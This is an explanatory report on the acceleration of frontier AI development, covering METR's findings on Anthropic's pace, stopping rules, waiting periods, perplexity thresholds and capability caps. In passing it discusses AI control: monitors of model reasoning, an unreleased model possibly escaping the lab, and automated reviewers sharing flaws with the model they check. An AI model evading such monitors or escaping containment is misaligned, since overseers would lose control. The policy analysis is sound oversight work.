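4. The developer sets an end date and a stopping rule beforehand. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes commitments of this kind, in which the developer delays if it lacks the protections that a dangerous ability requires.
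5. The developer's lead is long enough to cover the pause. Otherwise it needs an agreement with its rivals. Scientific American reports Anthropic's view that a pause in AI development would hold only if the leading companies took part.
6. Someone outside the company can check the other conditions. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

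A stopping rule depends on the quality of the test that triggers it. Karnofsky notes that most tests involve tasks far easier than those needed for a catastrophe, so a developer can be reassured when a model fails them but can't tell whether a model that passes is dangerous. He therefore suggests preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could realistically run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Such a test could take weeks, so a developer planning a two-month sprint would have to prepare it before starting.

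Outside checks have improved since the summer. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools in October. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can publicly describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. An evaluator with this access could confirm when a sprint began, whether it ended on time and where the weights were.

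Meeting all six conditions still wouldn't erase what people learned, and how much that matters depends on where the new capability came from. Deleting the model removes most of what the sprint added if the developer only used more chips with a known method. But if the developer discovered a much better method, most of the danger may remain after deletion because people still know how to use that method.

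### How AI research by AI shortens the time to stop

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster. Suppose a developer sees a warning sign when its models are 12 months of ordinary progress away from a catastrophic ability. If progress is twice as fast as usual, the developer has six months to respond. If the pace starts at double and keeps rising, doubling every three months, it has less than four. A developer that needs four months to test the model, settle internal disagreements and stop would be too late.

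METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months once AI agents automate AI research. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists possible obstacles, including the time needed to retrain models and the cost of experiments, but considers none of them decisive. It also warns that the fastest progress might come just as dangerous new abilities appear and older safety methods stop working. The developer would then have less time to respond when it most needed new safeguards.

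Stopping may also become harder because staff understand less of their own systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If they spend no more time on review, each line gets an eighth as much human attention. Automated reviewers can help, but they may share the faults of the model that wrote the code if they come from the same family.

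### METR's finding on Anthropic's pace

METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is the best outside evidence of how much AI is speeding up a frontier company. METR's investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. Anthropic gave METR internal test scores, figures on training and computing, and staff surveys. METR conducted about 15 interviews, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

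METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It found that the score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The report that accompanied Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

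METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This suggests that much of the extra progress came from better methods, which Anthropic can't delete to undo a sprint. But Anthropic has kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how easily those methods would spread.

METR is very uncertain about its estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. Staff mostly use the models as assistants, and METR sees only early signs that fully autonomous research will soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company. A programmer who finishes a task 12 times as fast may still have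 to wait a week for an experiment.

Others have suggested different causes for recent acceleration. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether Anthropic had simply caught up with its competitors or spent unusually heavily on one model. METR's computing data count against heavy spending as the main cause, but METR accepts that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. Those models had already arrived during METR's comparison period, so they don't easily explain another doubling.

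The index could also exaggerate progress because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. But METR worries that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report. An acceleration is fairly well supported even with METR's wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, but the claim that AI caused four-fifths of it is much less certain.

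METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year, but its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the investigation team, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. If Anthropic agrees, its promises to delay in certain competitive situations would apply to its current models. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands.

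METR published its findings 12 weeks after it started its investigation. At double speed, Anthropic would have made about 24 weeks of ordinary progress in that time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. A review as long as METR's would end after a two-month sprint was over, so the evaluators have to be inside the company before the sprint begins.

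### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Companies have proposed four rules that could help keep fast development under control. Two would delay a new model's use in research, and two would limit how capable models may become.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would leave alone | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | New frontier models doing research on more capable ones | Safety, alignment and security work | Evaluators could inspect records of use |
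| Amodei's legal wait of 60 to 90 days | The same at every frontier company, for large advances | Other uses of the model | Embedded evaluators could report to an agency |
| Pachocki's thresholds | Models passing an agreed score before monitoring improves | Gains that don't affect the score | A neutral tester could measure each model |
| Altman and Brockman's adjustable cap | AI getting too far ahead of people | Progress below the cap | OpenAI hasn't named anyone to check it |

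Anthropic already applies the 14-day wait to its own models. Amodei wants Congress to impose the longer wait on all frontier companies and let an agency extend it. He compares this wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

In an invented example, a new model needs six weeks to build its successor, and each later generation takes 30 percent less time than the one before. Each model has to wait before it starts on the next. The table measures time from the day the first model finishes training.

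| Wait for each new model | Time to build five more generations | Time to build ten more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 14 days | 27 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 60 days | 59 weeks | 105 weeks |
| 90 days | 81 weeks | 148 weeks |

Without a wait, the last five generations take less than three weeks in total, which leaves no time to study any of them. A 60-day wait makes each generation take at least 60 days, however fast the research becomes. Older models would continue the research during the wait, so the real delays would be shorter.

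How much shorter depends on how often new models arrive. If Anthropic finished one every six weeks, a 14-day wait would keep its researchers on the previous model for a third of the time. A 60-day wait would always keep them one or two models behind, if each model was a large enough advance to trigger the wait. The AI Futures Project's rule about older models would be much stricter, with a suggested minimum age of nine months.

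The exemption for safety work is reasonable, because the wait exists partly to give people time to study the model. It is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse, because research that makes a model better at following instructions can make it both safer and more useful. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety. An evaluator could check a random sample of the model's tasks, including some the company classed as safety work.

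The longer legal wait has critics on both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulator, and that established companies would write rules to shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker also points to Google, which has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and shows no sign of slowing. Google's pace is a better argument for a legal wait than against it, because a voluntary wait at Anthropic doesn't bind Google. Le Pogam's concern about the regulator is more serious, since it could use its power to extend a wait to punish a company. A law could reduce this danger by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and giving companies a quick appeal to a court.

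Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports the opposite criticism. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, says slowing down isn't enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A waiting period doesn't stop a company from training a model that is too dangerous to run at all. In his outline, Amodei partly addresses this by also calling for rules that would block models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved too.

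Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that companies should keep advancing their research but test models more thoroughly before release, as drug companies do. This comparison works for harms to customers but less well for a development sprint, because an unreleased model, unlike an experimental drug, might escape the laboratory or help design a stronger successor.

### Limits based on perplexity

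Pachocki's proposal, published on November 22, would stop developers at an agreed level of capability until they could understand and monitor their models better. He wants to measure that level partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

The test divides a text that the model hasn't seen into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

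log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower scores mean better predictions. For example, a model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 has a log-perplexity of about 1.04 and a perplexity of about 2.8. Its average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki's OpenAI post *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores for several generations of models. The table converts each score into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

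| Models | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in steps |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Make major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction came with large and surprising changes in ability. Pachocki says nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score. This is a good reason to approach the next range carefully, but it also means a developer can't use the score to tell which dangers to prepare for. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) clarifies that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki proposes.

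The measure is useful for a sprint because developers can track the score during pretraining, so they could stop a run at the limit before anyone had turned the model into a capable agent. A limit on computing power would be easier to get around, because better methods let a company reach the same capability with fewer chips. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus makes a similar point in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

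The main weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, including its reasoning models. The proposal therefore needs other tests too, as Pachocki himself says.

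Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 225. If one company divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average scores per token are 0.90 and 1.13. That difference is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5's score to 0.80. Dividing by characters instead would solve this problem, but scores would still depend on the choice of text. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its internal code, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. An independent body could hold a secret collection of texts and test every company's models on it.

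PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the scores can't be directly compared, while Google DeepMind researchers warn that a good score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Mint's *Explained* adds a problem that Pachocki acknowledges. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach that limit, smaller improvements will represent larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

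Pachocki hasn't set a first limit or a date. His example of a milestone for passing a limit is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. That would be valuable, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify how to measure success or who would verify it. Without those details, a company could declare its newest monitor good enough and continue past the limit.

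### A cap that can rise

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would apply even to AI that behaved as its developers intended, and it could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. OpenAI wants the safeguards required at the first capability threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models.

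A rising cap makes more sense than a fixed one, since better monitoring could make a previously dangerous level of capability manageable. But companies that profit from a higher cap will find reasons to feel more confident. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the plan a "high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman rely on agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law.

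The proposals would work better together. A capability limit could stop a sprint before it produced a model too dangerous to study, and a waiting period could keep a permitted model from immediately building the next one. Embedded evaluators could check compliance with both. But a company that broke a limit would keep what its researchers had learned, even if a regulator made it delete the model. Penalties should therefore be large enough to outweigh the value of that knowledge.

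### Growing compute favours a delay

A delay is easier to undo than a sprint. If Anthropic decides in January that its six-week delay was unnecessary, it can start training with more chips than it had in November and make up part of the lost time. In Gan's model, a developer that pauses for a year at the start and then resumes normal spending on research finishes only about five months late.

After a sprint, however, growing compute makes a deleted model easier to rebuild, so deleting it provides less protection as time passes. In the earlier example, the successful training run needed 100 units of compute. If a rival learns the method and its compute doubles every six months, the share of its compute needed for that run will fall by three-quarters within a year.

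This favours delay when a developer doesn't know whether its next discovery will be dangerous. The argument is weaker if rivals are only weeks from making the same discovery, because keeping it secret would gain little time. But companies usually can't tell how close their rivals are, and a developer in a hurry will find it easy to believe they are very close.
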